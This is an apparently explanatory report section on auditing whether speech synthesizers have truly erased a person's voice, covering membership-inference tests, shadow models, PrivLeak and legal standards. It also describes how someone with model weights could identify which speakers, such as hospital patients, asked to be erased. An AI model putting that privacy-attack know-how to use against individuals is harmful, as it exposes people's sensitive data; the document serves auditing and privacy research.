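Dong and colleagues also tested what their attacks detected on the datasets they considered relatively clean. They replaced each clip with silence, noise, or a synthetic version of the same content. For speech, they generated the synthetic version from the transcripts with CosyVoice 2, using reference voices from LibriSpeech. On VoxPopuli, the synthetic speech lowered the AUC from 0.620 to 0.484 for Audio Flamingo 3 and from 0.681 to 0.498 for Music Flamingo. Silence and noise also brought the AUC close to chance. They conclude that the models memorize a particular voice together with particular words, rather than either one alone.

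The evidence for this is thin. VoxPopuli's acoustic baseline was 0.667, so its training and test recordings already differed in sound, and synthetic speech removes that difference along with the voice. On SPGISpeech, which was properly matched, the attacks started at only 0.519 and 0.507, so their scores had little room to fall. The experiment also changed the voice while keeping the words and did not test the reverse, so it suggests that the words alone are not enough but does not show whether the voice alone would be.

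That untested case matters most for an erased speaker, whose held-out recordings have the same voice but new words. If a synthesizer stored only the pairing, a test on held-out recordings would find nothing, even if the training clips had left a strong trace. But the two Flamingo models output text and never learned to predict a voice, which is what a synthesizer learns to do, so any conclusion about synthesizers from this experiment is an inference.

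### Finding comparable speakers

Ideally, the developer draws the unseen speakers at random from the corpus before training and leaves them out, as Proboszcz and colleagues urge. Reserving 99 of VALL-E's 7,000 readers would set aside only about 1.4 percent of the total, but the developer can't do this after the model is trained. The official test portion of a corpus is a poor substitute if it differs from the training portion as much as LibriSpeech's does.

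Matching speakers afterwards is possible but unreliable. Das and colleagues examined an image dataset whose creators had chosen members and non-members with similar captions. The groups were hard to tell apart on average, but unusual captions still identified some members. At a false positive rate of 1 percent, a blind test found 8.9 percent of members, while the best attack found 2.5 percent. Speakers matched on average noise and age could likewise differ at the extremes, which the auditor examines.

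Poorly chosen unseen speakers can bias the test in either direction. If they are harder to predict than the erased speaker for reasons unrelated to training, the auditor may falsely accuse the developer. If one of them was in the training data under another name, that person's low loss makes the erased speaker's loss look less unusual, so the auditor is less likely to accuse the developer. Cooper and colleagues found such contamination in text, where a book published after a model's training still contained passages from Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven".

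Using identical transcripts removes differences in the text. An erased speaker who cooperates with the audit could record 50 new sentences, and 99 other people could read the same sentences into the same microphone. This requires 100 recording sessions and still leaves differences in accent, pace and pauses. The new recordings may also sound so unlike the old ones, made years earlier in another room, that they weaken any trace of the original training.

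### Subtracting another loss

The auditor can correct for differences that remain after choosing the speakers by subtracting each speaker's loss from the loss under a reference model, as Kandpal and colleagues did for writers. They justify this with the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which proves that no test detects more than a likelihood ratio test at a given false positive rate. The proof assumes that both probabilities in the ratio are exact, but a real reference model only approximates them.

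*Membership Inference Attacks against Language Models via Neighbourhood Comparison* (2023) finds that reference-based attacks are highly fragile when the reference model's training data differs from the target's. Suppose a synthesizer was trained on American and Scottish readers, and the reference model only on Americans. A Scottish woman might have a loss of 4.50 under the reference model and 4.20 under the synthesizer even if neither was trained on her voice, because the synthesizer learned from other Scots. That difference of 0.30 would be five times as large as a trace of 0.06 left by training on her. Comparing her with unseen Scottish speakers would remove most of the difference caused by the other Scots.

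If the speaker's recordings entered the training data during fine-tuning, the model from before fine-tuning can serve as the reference, as it did for Kandpal and colleagues. With this reference, the text attack in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) needs only one pass through each model. If the speaker was in the original training data, someone has to find or train a suitable reference model. Making that model more like the target trained without the speaker brings the compute required closer to that of full retraining.

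An auditor with the weights from before and after the erasure can compare the same clips under both:

change = (loss after the erasure) − (loss before it)

The microphone, text and accent are the same before and after erasure, so their effects on the change in loss largely cancel. Subtracting the average change for unseen speakers also removes the effect of any general damage to the model. The method takes very little computation, but it needs the original weights, which a developer who has honoured a deletion request may no longer have.

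This difference measures how much of a speaker's influence the erasure removed, but not how much remains. The invented narrator's loss rose by 0.02, from 4.12 to 4.14, while an influence of 0.06 remained. A speaker whose recordings had only ever had an influence of 0.02 would show the same rise after a perfect erasure.

### Shadow models and the likelihood-ratio attack

Shadow models provide the most thorough correction. The likelihood-ratio attack from *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, known as LiRA, relies on them, and *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) still describes it as the main benchmark. The researchers train many models on random halves of the data, so that half the models include any given example. They convert the models' confidence on the example to a scale on which it is roughly normal, then fit one normal curve to the models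 that include it and another to those that don't. The score is

Λ = (height of the "included" curve at the target's value) / (height of the "excluded" curve there)

*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) describes an offline version that needs less computation. It uses only the "excluded" curve to estimate how often a model that never trained on the example would be at least as confident. On the image classifier, at a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, the raw loss detected no members, the full attack with 256 shadow models detected 8.4 percent, and the offline version detected 7.1 percent.

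To apply this attack to speakers, the auditor would train each shadow model on a random half of the people and measure the loss on held-out clips. But the attack deteriorated quickly with fewer than 64 models, and training even 64 versions of F5-TTS one after another would take well over a year. The attack also detected fewer members when the shadow models' training data came from a different source than the target's.

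With only a few models, the auditor has only a rough estimate of how much the loss varies between training runs. Suppose the average loss on the speaker's clips is 4.20 under models trained without her, with a standard deviation of 0.02, and 4.14 under the erased model, which is three standard deviations lower. If the mean and standard deviation came from many shadow models, the p-value would be about 0.001. If they came from four, a t-test that allows for the uncertainty in those estimates would give about 0.04.

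The erased model also differs from ordinary "excluded" models because it has undergone erasure, which may have changed its losses in general. A fairer comparison would apply the same erasure to the shadow models that never trained on the speaker. This should be feasible with Teacher-Guided Unlearning, which Kim and colleagues applied to someone outside the training data.

Before doing any of this, an auditor could calculate the ratio of the synthesizer's average loss on new data to its average loss on training data. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* finds a strong relationship between this ratio and LiRA's success.

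### One erased speaker against 99 unseen speakers

Suppose the auditor has one erased speaker and 99 unseen ones, and calculates a single number for each person, such as the average loss over all their clips after any correction. If no trace remains and the people are truly comparable, the erased speaker is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. Cooper and colleagues use the same reasoning for passages of text. The one-sided p-value is

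p = (1 + number of unseen speakers whose loss is as low or lower) / (99 + 1)

If two unseen speakers have a lower loss than the erased speaker, p is 0.03. If none do, p is 0.01, the smallest value this test can give. Neither more recorded audio nor a wider gap between the erased speaker's loss and everyone else's can reduce p further.

More clips do make each person's average more precise, but the benefit soon runs out. Suppose that people's true average losses have a standard deviation of 0.10 nats and that one person's clips vary around their average by 0.28. With m clips per person, the standard deviation of the measured averages is

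√(0.10² + 0.28² / m)

The table shows how well the test would then separate speakers with a remaining trace of 0.06 from unseen speakers.

| Clips per speaker | Standard deviation of the averages | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.297 | 0.56 |
| 25 | 0.115 | 0.64 |
| 200 | 0.102 | 0.66 |
| Unlimited | 0.100 | 0.66 |

A t-test on clips, like the one Proboszcz and colleagues used, doesn't account for these differences between people. With 200 clips per person and the same invented numbers, it would give a p-value below 0.01 for about a third of unseen speakers.

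*Statistical Testing on ASR Performance via Blockwise Bootstrap* (Liu and Peng, 2019) measured the effect of ignoring correlation between related utterances when comparing speech recognizers. In a simulation with groups of 30 related utterances, 95 percent confidence intervals that ignored the grouping contained the true value only 41 percent of the time when the correlation was 0.4, and 78 percent when it was 0.05. On real meeting recordings, intervals that accounted for the grouping were about twice as wide as those that ignored it. The paper resamples whole groups instead of single utterances, and *How Much Prosody Does Your ASR Encoder Already Know* (2026) likewise resamples whole speakers. With only one erased speaker, however, that side of the comparison has no other speakers to resample.

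Correcting each loss with a good reference model would help more than adding clips. If the correction reduced the differences between people from 0.10 to 0.03, the AUC for the same trace would rise from 0.66 to 0.92. The chance that the erased speaker had the lowest loss of all 100 people would rise from about 4 percent to about 32 percent. At the 0.01 level, the test would still miss the trace about two times in three.

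### Ten erased speakers

With ten erased speakers and 99 unseen ones, the auditor can test each erased speaker separately or all ten together. Testing them separately raises the risk of a false alarm. If no traces remain, the chance that at least one of the ten has a lower loss than all 99 unseen speakers is 10/109, or about 9 percent. The standard correction divides the 0.01 threshold by ten, which requires a p-value of 0.001 or less, but the smallest p-value possible with 99 unseen speakers is 0.01.

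Testing the erased speakers as a group is much more powerful. A rank-sum test ranks all 109 people by loss and adds up the ranks of the ten erased speakers. If those ten had the lowest losses, the p-value would be about one in 43 trillion. A more realistic target is p = 0.01, which requires an AUC of about 0.72 between the erased and unseen speakers. In the invented example, the trace would typically miss that target without a reference model, giving a p-value of about 0.04, and meet it easily with a reference model.

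A positive result would show that the erased speakers as a group have unusually low losses, but it couldn't identify which of them left a trace. The comparison also requires both groups to be chosen by the same rule. For the ten people whom Kim and colleagues erased, the unseen speakers should be readers with a similar amount of audio. If the ten shared an accent that the others lacked, their losses could all be low because of the accent, and they would no longer count as ten independent cases.

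### What a false positive rate of 0.1 percent requires

*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* recommends judging attacks at false positive rates of 0.1 percent or less. In *VoxGuard*, Tsaprazlis, Lertpetchpun and colleagues (2025) also favour low rates for systems that disguise voices. They found that attacks with similar equal error rates (the rate at which misses and false positives are equally common) could differ in strength by orders of magnitude at low false positive rates.

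For one erased speaker, the rank test needs at least 999 unseen speakers to reach p = 0.001, and the erased speaker must have a lower loss than all of them. The smaller corpora have far fewer speakers. VCTK has 110, so even a test with 99 unseen speakers would leave only 11 for training and erasure.

A threshold set at the lowest loss among 999 people has a false positive rate of 0.1 percent on average, but the rate varies from sample to sample. By the formula Cooper and colleagues use, it lies between about 0.003 and 0.37 percent for 95 percent of such samples. To show with 95 percent confidence that a fixed threshold has a rate below 0.1 percent, the auditor would have to test it on about 3,000 more unseen speakers without a false alarm.

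An auditor with only 99 unseen speakers could fit a normal curve to their losses, as LiRA does with shadow models, and use it to estimate the loss that only one unseen speaker in a thousand would fall below. But the auditor can't check with 99 speakers whether the curve is accurate that far from the average, and a few unusually predictable voices would make it wrong.

The auditor must also choose the score, the noise levels and the prompts before looking at the erased speaker's results. Trying five scores and reporting the best one can raise the false positive rate from 0.1 percent to as much as 0.5 percent, however many unseen speakers there are.

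## What a test result says about an erased voice

A lower loss for an erased speaker than for unseen speakers suggests that the erased speaker's recordings still influence the model. A successful erasure should usually produce a loss within the range for unseen speakers. A loss above that range suggests over-erasure, which means that the model now predicts the person's speech worse than if it had never trained on their recordings. Each result has other possible explanations. For example, a damaged model can also produce a loss within the range for unseen speakers.

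### A loss below the range

If the auditor has chosen comparable speakers and corrected for differences between recordings, a lower loss for the erased speaker than for nearly all the others is good evidence of a remaining trace. But the low loss could also come from an unusually predictable voice, or from a relative with a similar voice in the training data. The developer may also have missed recordings that the person made under another name, in which case the trace is real.

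A low loss does not show how much of the influence the erasure removed. For that, the auditor also needs the original model and a retrained one. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Deletion You Can Check*, calculate the following fraction for text models:

fraction = (loss after erasure − loss before erasure) / (loss after retraining − loss before erasure)

A value of 0 means the loss has not moved, and a value of 1 means it has moved as far as retraining would move it. The invented narrator had a loss of 4.12 before her erasure, 4.14 after it and 4.20 under models trained without her, so her fraction is 0.25.

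Some of that movement may not come from the erasure. Gulati and Wunder fine-tuned two small language models and later treated 200 of the training documents as deleted. When they repeated the fine-tuning on the same data with different random choices, the fraction stayed near zero. But a routine update on 200 new documents, with nothing deleted, raised it to 0.13 for scientific abstracts and 0.06 for books. A developer could present a slightly higher loss after an ordinary update as progress toward erasure. Gulati and Wunder require a fraction of at least 0.5 for the deleted documents and almost no movement for the retained ones.

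### A loss within the range

Most auditors would probably report nothing unusual about the narrator's result, even though three-quarters of her original influence is still in the model. Suppose again that unseen speakers' average losses have a mean of 4.26 and a standard deviation of 0.10. Her loss of 4.14 is then lower than about 88 of the 99 unseen speakers' losses, which gives a p-value of about 0.12.

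A trace is even easier to miss when the person's voice is hard to predict. If a speaker's loss would be 4.45 without training on their recordings, a trace of 0.10 lowers it only to 4.35, which is still above average.

The test may also be too weak to detect anything. *UNO* (2025) reports a loss-based membership test on image generators before and after erasure. The result was the same for every model trained on ImageNet photographs. The original model trained on handwritten digits showed a small leak, but only for the images that the researchers did not try to erase. An attacker using the best threshold would have guessed membership correctly 52.7 percent of the time. If a test barely detects training data before an erasure, it can't show that the erasure removed it.

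Another possible cause is a poor comparison group. Gulati and Wunder compared deleted documents with supposedly unseen ones under two models retrained without the deleted documents, where the AUC should have been about 0.5. It was 0.47 for abstracts on both models, but 0.12 and 0.26 for books. The two sets of books came from different populations, and the test was partly detecting that difference. For one model, they replaced the comparison books with unused books from the same pool as the deleted ones, and the AUC rose from 0.26 to 0.52. They now accept a comparison only if the AUC under the retrained model is between 0.45 and 0.55.

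A normal result can also come from a broken model. Gulati and Wunder tried seven strengths of a method that combines gradient ascent on the deleted documents with ordinary training on the rest. At four of them, the average AUC for the abstracts fell within the accepted band, but perplexity on the retained documents rose by a factor of between 13 and 49 million. A synthesizer that predicted everyone's speech equally badly would also put the erased speaker within the accepted band. An auditor should check the loss and the word error rate on other speakers before interpreting a normal result.

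### One narrator and four models

The next example uses a flow-matching synthesizer, because researchers have applied both steering and redirection to such systems. The steered model keeps its original weights, but a program alters its activations as it runs, as in TruS (Lee, Shin and Lee). The redirected model was trained with Teacher-Guided Unlearning, so it responds to her voice prompt in a random voice.

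The table gives invented average losses for her held-out recordings. The last row gives the lowest and highest losses among 99 unseen speakers, each scored without a prompt and then with their own prompt. These ranges are assumed to be the same for every model.

| Model (invented losses) | No prompt | Own prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.770 | 0.695 |
| Retrained without her | 0.790 | 0.700 |
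| Steered, with steering off | 0.770 | 0.695 |
| Steered, with steering on | 0.790 | 0.760 |
| Redirected | 0.780 | 0.900 |
| Unseen speakers | 0.775–0.845 | 0.690–0.750 |

Without a prompt, the original model's loss is lower on the erased speaker's recordings than on those of any unseen speaker, so the test detects that she was in the training data. With her own prompt, the loss on her recordings is within the range for unseen speakers, because the prompt supplies most of what the model learned from her recordings.

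With steering on and no prompt, the steered model's loss happens to match the retrained model's. An auditor with access only to the steered system could conclude that the developer had removed the speaker's influence, although all of it remains in the weights. Auditors should therefore score the weights directly, without any program that changes how the model runs.

After redirection, the speaker's loss is far above the range when the model is given her prompt and within the range when it isn't. Only a comparison with the retrained model shows that half of her original influence of 0.020 remains. If the auditor averaged the two conditions, the high loss with the prompt would hide this remaining influence.

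### Why her own prompt should raise the loss

The high loss in the redirected row is a prediction based on how Kim and colleagues trained Voicebox with Teacher-Guided Unlearning, not a measurement. In flow matching, the predicted direction implies an estimate of the clean spectrogram, and the loss is the squared error of that estimate divided by (1 − λ)², where λ is the fraction of the way from noise to speech. Given the narrator's prompt, the redirected model should estimate a spectrogram in someone else's voice. A loss test compares that estimate with her real recording, so the error includes the difference between the two voices.

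A simplified calculation shows where on the line this error should be largest. Suppose that the prompt leads the model to expect the value m for one number in the spectrogram, with a variance of 0.25, and that the noise has a variance of 1. If the model combines this expectation with the noisy mixture as well as possible, the difference between m and the real value x adds the following amount to the average loss:

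(x − m)² × (1 − λ)² / [(1 − λ)² + 0.25λ²]²

The multiplier on (x − m)² is 1 at λ = 0, about 2.6 at λ = 0.5, 1 at λ = 0.8 and 0.2 at λ = 0.9. Near the clean end, the mixture contains her real voice, so a wrong expectation matters little. The rise should be clearest around the middle of the line, where Sesmat and colleagues found the strongest signal of memorization in music models. With her prompt, over-erasure could therefore hide a trace at the points where the auditor would look for it.

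The prediction may still be wrong, because the model never received this combination of prompt and mixture during unlearning and may rely mainly on the mixture.

Without a prompt, a trace could survive, although the long further training may have weakened it. Her loss in that condition could plausibly fall anywhere between the original model's and the retrained model's, and the value in the table is just the midpoint.

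### A high loss can reveal who asked to be erased

An unusually high loss is itself a privacy problem. Anyone with the weights could collect recordings of many people from public interviews, score each person with their own prompt, and look for losses far above the rest. In the invented example, the narrator's loss of 0.900 would stand out because no unseen speaker's loss exceeds 0.750. The erasure causes this exposure, since her loss would look ordinary under a retrained model.

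This loss would show that the developer had blocked her voice, probably because she asked. It would not prove that her recordings had been in the training data, since Kim and colleagues could also suppress a speaker whose recordings had never been in it. This may not matter for a well-known actor, but if a hospital fine-tunes a synthesizer on recordings of patients with a speech disorder, anyone on the list of blocked voices is probably a patient.

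A high loss can also come from a noisy recording, a rare accent or general damage to the model. Scoring the same clips with and without the prompt helps distinguish these causes from redirection, which should raise the loss mainly when the prompt is present. Noise should raise it in both conditions.

The closest measured example of over-erasure in speech comes from the recognizer that Ok and colleagues trained to forget five people. A method called SCRUB, which pushes a model's answers on the forgotten data away from the original model's, lowered the membership score on those people's held-out clips to 43.0 percent, well below the target of 52.7 percent set by the retrained model. It also left the recognizer with a word error rate of 99.6 percent on the five speakers, compared with about 7 percent on everyone else. That difference is enough to identify the forgotten speakers without a membership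 test.

*Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks* (FUMA; Deepak, Mou and colleagues, 2025) tested 258 language models altered by four erasure methods and identified the erased examples with up to 99 percent accuracy. In a student-project version of the work, Mou reports that the 99 percent figure came from attacks that use gradients, which show how a small change in each weight would alter the loss. Attacks that used only the loss barely beat guessing. A normal loss therefore does not guarantee that the erasure left no trace.

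Someone who has the model from before and after the erasure can often identify the deleted data, even if the developer erased it correctly. Gulati and Wunder compared each training document's loss under the original model with its loss under a model retrained without the deleted documents. The change in loss separated deleted documents from retained ones with an AUC above 0.99. *Towards Benchmarking Privacy Vulnerabilities in Selective Forgetting with Large Language Models* (2025) likewise finds that comparing the two versions reveals more than querying the original model alone. If a developer has already published the original weights, as with F5-TTS, releasing the new version could help identify the speakers whose data was erased.

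These attacks are less precise when few people have asked for erasure. Suppose that 10 of 7,000 speakers did, and that a test detects nine of them with a false positive rate of 1 percent. It also flags about 70 other speakers, so only 11 percent of the flagged names are correct. At a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, 56 percent are correct. Redirection could produce a loss so extreme that false alarms would be even rarer.

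### PrivLeak, a measure of under- and over-erasure

Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, a set of tests for erasure in language models, propose a measure that penalizes an unusually high loss as well as a low one. It starts from the AUC between the erased passages and new ones, using the Min-K% score, which averages the loss over a passage's least probable tokens. Here the AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen erased passage has a higher loss than a randomly chosen new one. The measure is

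PrivLeak = 100 × (AUC of the altered model − AUC of the retrained model) / AUC of the retrained model

A large negative value means the erased passages are still too easy to predict, and a large positive value means they have become too hard to predict. Lee, Huang and colleagues accept values between −5 and 5. They fine-tuned a language model with seven billion parameters on BBC news articles, then applied eight erasure methods, four of which are shown in the table. The last column shows how well the model answers questions about articles it was supposed to remember.

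| Model | PrivLeak | Score on retained articles |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −99.8 | 55.2 |
| Retrained | 0.0 | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 5.2 | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent, plus training on retained articles | 108.1 | 27.3 |
| Gradient ascent, plus a penalty for changing answers on retained articles | −96.1 | 44.8 |
| Task vector (subtracting a change in the weights) | −99.8 | 55.8 |

Plain gradient ascent nearly passes, but the model can no longer answer anything. Adding ordinary training on the retained articles leaves the model more useful, but with severe over-erasure. This method's PrivLeak was 108.1, close to the maximum of about 113 set by the retrained model's AUC of 0.47. More recent methods do better on the same articles. *GROM* (2026) reports a PrivLeak of −3.8.

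About 27 percent of unseen speakers have a lower loss than the invented narrator under the retrained model, and about 11.5 percent do under the erased one. These shares are the two AUCs, so her PrivLeak is about −58. PrivLeak shows a trace that her rank among the unseen speakers did not, because it accounts for how easy her voice was to predict in the first place.

PrivLeak is harder to interpret for one speaker than for a large set of documents. Its minimum is always −100, but its maximum depends on the retrained model and is 265 for the narrator. A score of 60 is therefore a smaller fraction of the largest possible error in its direction than a score of −60. *EvoMU* (2026) also warns that the underlying Min-K% score can vary widely between random samples of the data. For speech, an auditor would probably do better to report the two AUCs and the difference in loss than PrivLeak.

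In *Speech Unlearning*, Cheng and Amiri (2025) use membership inference to judge erasure in speech classifiers for keyword spotting and speaker identification. For generated speech, the survey *Multimodal Unlearning Across Vision, Language, Video, and Audio* (2026) describes the similarity score and spk-ZRF, which both measure only the output.

### How a weak test can give false assurance

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues show in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (2024) that an unlearning method can look successful mainly because the test is weak. They trained 256 image classifiers on random halves of a dataset, then erased 40 different random sets of 200 images from each one, producing more than 10,000 altered models.

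The weaker of the two tests trains a single classifier to distinguish erased images from new ones by the altered model's outputs. The stronger one, U-LiRA, adapts the likelihood-ratio attack to erasure. For each image, it fits one normal curve to the outputs of 128 models that trained on the image and then erased it, and another to the outputs of 128 models that never trained on it.

Before any erasure, both tests identified membership correctly more than 78 percent of the time. After the two most effective erasure methods, the weaker test's accuracy fell below 55 percent, which alone would make the erasure look nearly successful, but U-LiRA's advantage over guessing was two to three times as large. If the weaker test's accuracy were 54 percent, for example, U-LiRA's would be 58 to 62 percent.

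The difference was larger for a language model. Hayes and colleagues fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2 on 1,000 ordinary examples and 300 invented ones, which included false statements, private details and random strings. U-LiRA's accuracy stayed above 80 percent after erasure for everything except the random strings. Those became hard to detect after two rounds of erasure but easier from the third round on, because the model's loss on them had become unusually high. By the tenth round, they were as easy to detect as before erasure.

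Some examples also lose their influence faster than others. If a developer erases ten speakers together and stops when their average loss is close to that of unseen speakers, some may still leave a trace in the model while others have an abnormally high loss. If five of the ten have a lower loss than every unseen speaker and five have a higher one, the AUC is exactly 0.5 and PrivLeak may be close to zero, although an attacker could pick out all ten. An auditor should therefore publish the result for each speaker as well as the group average.

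Erasure can also make other people easier to detect. Hayes and colleagues found that some erasure methods made membership easier to infer for more than half of the images that nobody had asked to erase. The results of Ok and colleagues suggest something similar for speech. The membership score on held-out clips from the 95 speakers who stayed in the training data rose from 70.4 percent in the original recognizer to between 74.2 and 78.0 percent after each of the six methods that act on the forgotten speakers. One likely reason is that these methods keep training on everyone who remains.

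### The argument that a passed test certifies removal

The case for treating a passed test as a certificate is strongest when the auditor has a retrained model for comparison. If the test clearly detected the person in the original model but can't distinguish the altered model from the retrained one, the simplest explanation is that the person's influence is gone or too small to matter.

If one test fails to detect an erased voice, another might still find it. The results of Hayes and colleagues support this, as does the success of gradient-based attacks. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) quantifies this limitation with a parameter ε, which bounds how much more likely any outcome can be under an altered model than under a retrained one, or the reverse. If ε is 0, the two models are indistinguishable, and at ε = 10, some outcomes may be about 22,000 times as likely under one as under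 the other. A membership test can prove that ε is at least a certain size but can never prove that it is small. For methods without a formal guarantee, the tests regularly put ε in the tens or higher. For certified methods, they established only very small lower bounds, as they should if the guarantees hold.

A defender can accept this and issue a narrower certificate specifying which test the model passed and how much access the tester had, which is reasonable for many purposes. U-LiRA needs hundreds of models, so few attackers could run it against a large synthesizer, and Hayes and colleagues found that the two tests ranked the erasure methods in a similar order. A test that needs less compute may therefore be enough to choose between two methods, but it is weak evidence that a person's recordings no longer affect the model.

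The stronger test is more practical for fine-tuned synthesizers. Hayes and colleagues ran it on PaLM 2 with only 40 fine-tuned models, 20 with the invented examples and 20 without. Someone could do the same with the kinds of synthesizer that Cai and colleagues fine-tuned on 50 or fewer speakers.

Developers can also tune a model to the test. They could raise the loss on an erased speaker's recordings and stop as soon as it matched the average for unseen speakers. The model would then pass without behaving like a retrained one in other respects. SAID, the method of Ok and colleagues, may be an unintentional example, since it matched the retrained recognizer on the membership score but not on transcription errors.

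Tuning an erasure to pass U-LiRA is difficult. Hayes and colleagues tried erasing each random string only until its loss reached the average under models that had never trained on it. But erasing the other strings kept pushing that string's loss up, and U-LiRA was still more than 75 percent accurate at the end. The researchers also point out that a different kind of erasure could defeat U-LiRA by producing losses that a normal curve fits badly.

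An auditor can make tuning harder by keeping the test recordings secret and choosing the noise levels and prompts before receiving the altered model. The speaker could record new sentences so that the developer could not train on them. The auditor can also add an unexpected measure, such as the loss after a slight change in pitch. These precautions help against a developer who adjusts one number, but probably less against one who can run a similar test privately.

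Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) show in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that training on different datasets can produce exactly the same model, so the weights alone can't establish which data a developer used. A developer could therefore claim to have erased data without changing the model at all. Thudi and colleagues conclude that an auditor can only check whether the developer followed a particular procedure.

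This is a strong argument against using a loss test to reconstruct a model's history. It is a weaker argument against using one to measure how well the model predicts the person's speech now, since two identical models predict it equally well. But a person with a legal right to deletion may care about both the model's history and its current predictions, and an auditor could examine the developer's training logs as well as the losses.

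Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Machine Unlearning*, are more optimistic about testing the model itself. Their audit, inspired by proof of ignorance, needs neither a retrained model nor a large set of shadow models, which would make it attractive for large synthesizers. They report that it reliably distinguished successful erasures from failed ones across six datasets and ten erasure methods. Retraining and further fine-tuning passed the audit, while methods that deliberately make the model worse on the erased data failed it and also damaged the model.

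They also found that methods based on estimates of the model's sensitivity to each weight failed to remove the data, even when the methods came with a formal certificate. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, by contrast, reported good results for certified methods. The two studies may have tested different certified methods, but a certificate still seems worth checking. Nobody appears to have applied either audit to speech.

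### When brief retraining restores the voice

Another reason to doubt a passed test is that an erased voice can return after a little more training. With Voicebox, erased voices returned after further training on those speakers' own audio and also after a later request to erase someone else's voice.

The return of a voice after retraining does not prove that the model had kept information from the original recordings, because a retrained model can also imitate people it never trained on. But if the developer tested the model only with the suppression in place, the result does not rule out retained information either, because the suppression may have hidden a trace that further training would uncover.

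A loss test could help distinguish these possibilities. The auditor would briefly train the altered model and the retrained one on the same recordings of other people. This should weaken the altered model's learned response to the erased speaker's prompt. The auditor would then score the erased speaker's held-out recordings under both models, with and without the prompt. If the altered model had the lower loss, that would suggest a trace of the original training. If the two losses were the same, the voice had probably returned only because the suppression wore off.

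The auditor could also train both models on one minute of the erased speaker's audio and measure the loss on the speaker's other recordings after every hundred steps. A model that still held information about the voice should improve faster at first. But the suppression may have taught the altered model to recognize the speaker, which could also speed up its recovery. To check this, the auditor could suppress the same speaker in the retrained model and repeat the experiment. Everything else these tests need exists for Voicebox-style models, but each test requires a retrained model, which is the most expensive part. None of these tests appears in the published work on synthesizers.

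### Membership tests as legal evidence

European data protection law gives people a right to erasure in certain circumstances, but Gulati and Wunder note that it does not define how to test whether erased data still influences a trained model. The nearest official guidance is Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024 by the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities. The opinion explains, among other things, when an AI model trained on personal data counts as anonymous.

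The Opinion counts a model as anonymous only if the chance of extracting training subjects' personal data from it, or of obtaining such data through queries, is insignificant. The assessment must consider all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use. The Opinion lists membership inference among the attacks a developer can test against, along with others such as reconstructing the training data. It also cautions that passing tests for known attacks is evidence of resistance only to those attacks, which is close to the narrower certificate described above.

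The Opinion gives a synthesizer fine-tuned on a person's recordings to mimic their voice as an example of a model that is clearly not anonymous. If the developer later suppresses the voice, a low similarity score would be evidence about what users can obtain through ordinary queries. A loss test is more relevant to what someone with the weights could infer. The Opinion covers anonymity and the lawful use of data, but it sets no threshold for deciding that a developer has erased one person from a model. An authority that received the narrator's result, with a p-value of 0.12 and no retrained model for comparison, would have to decide for itself how much weight to give it.
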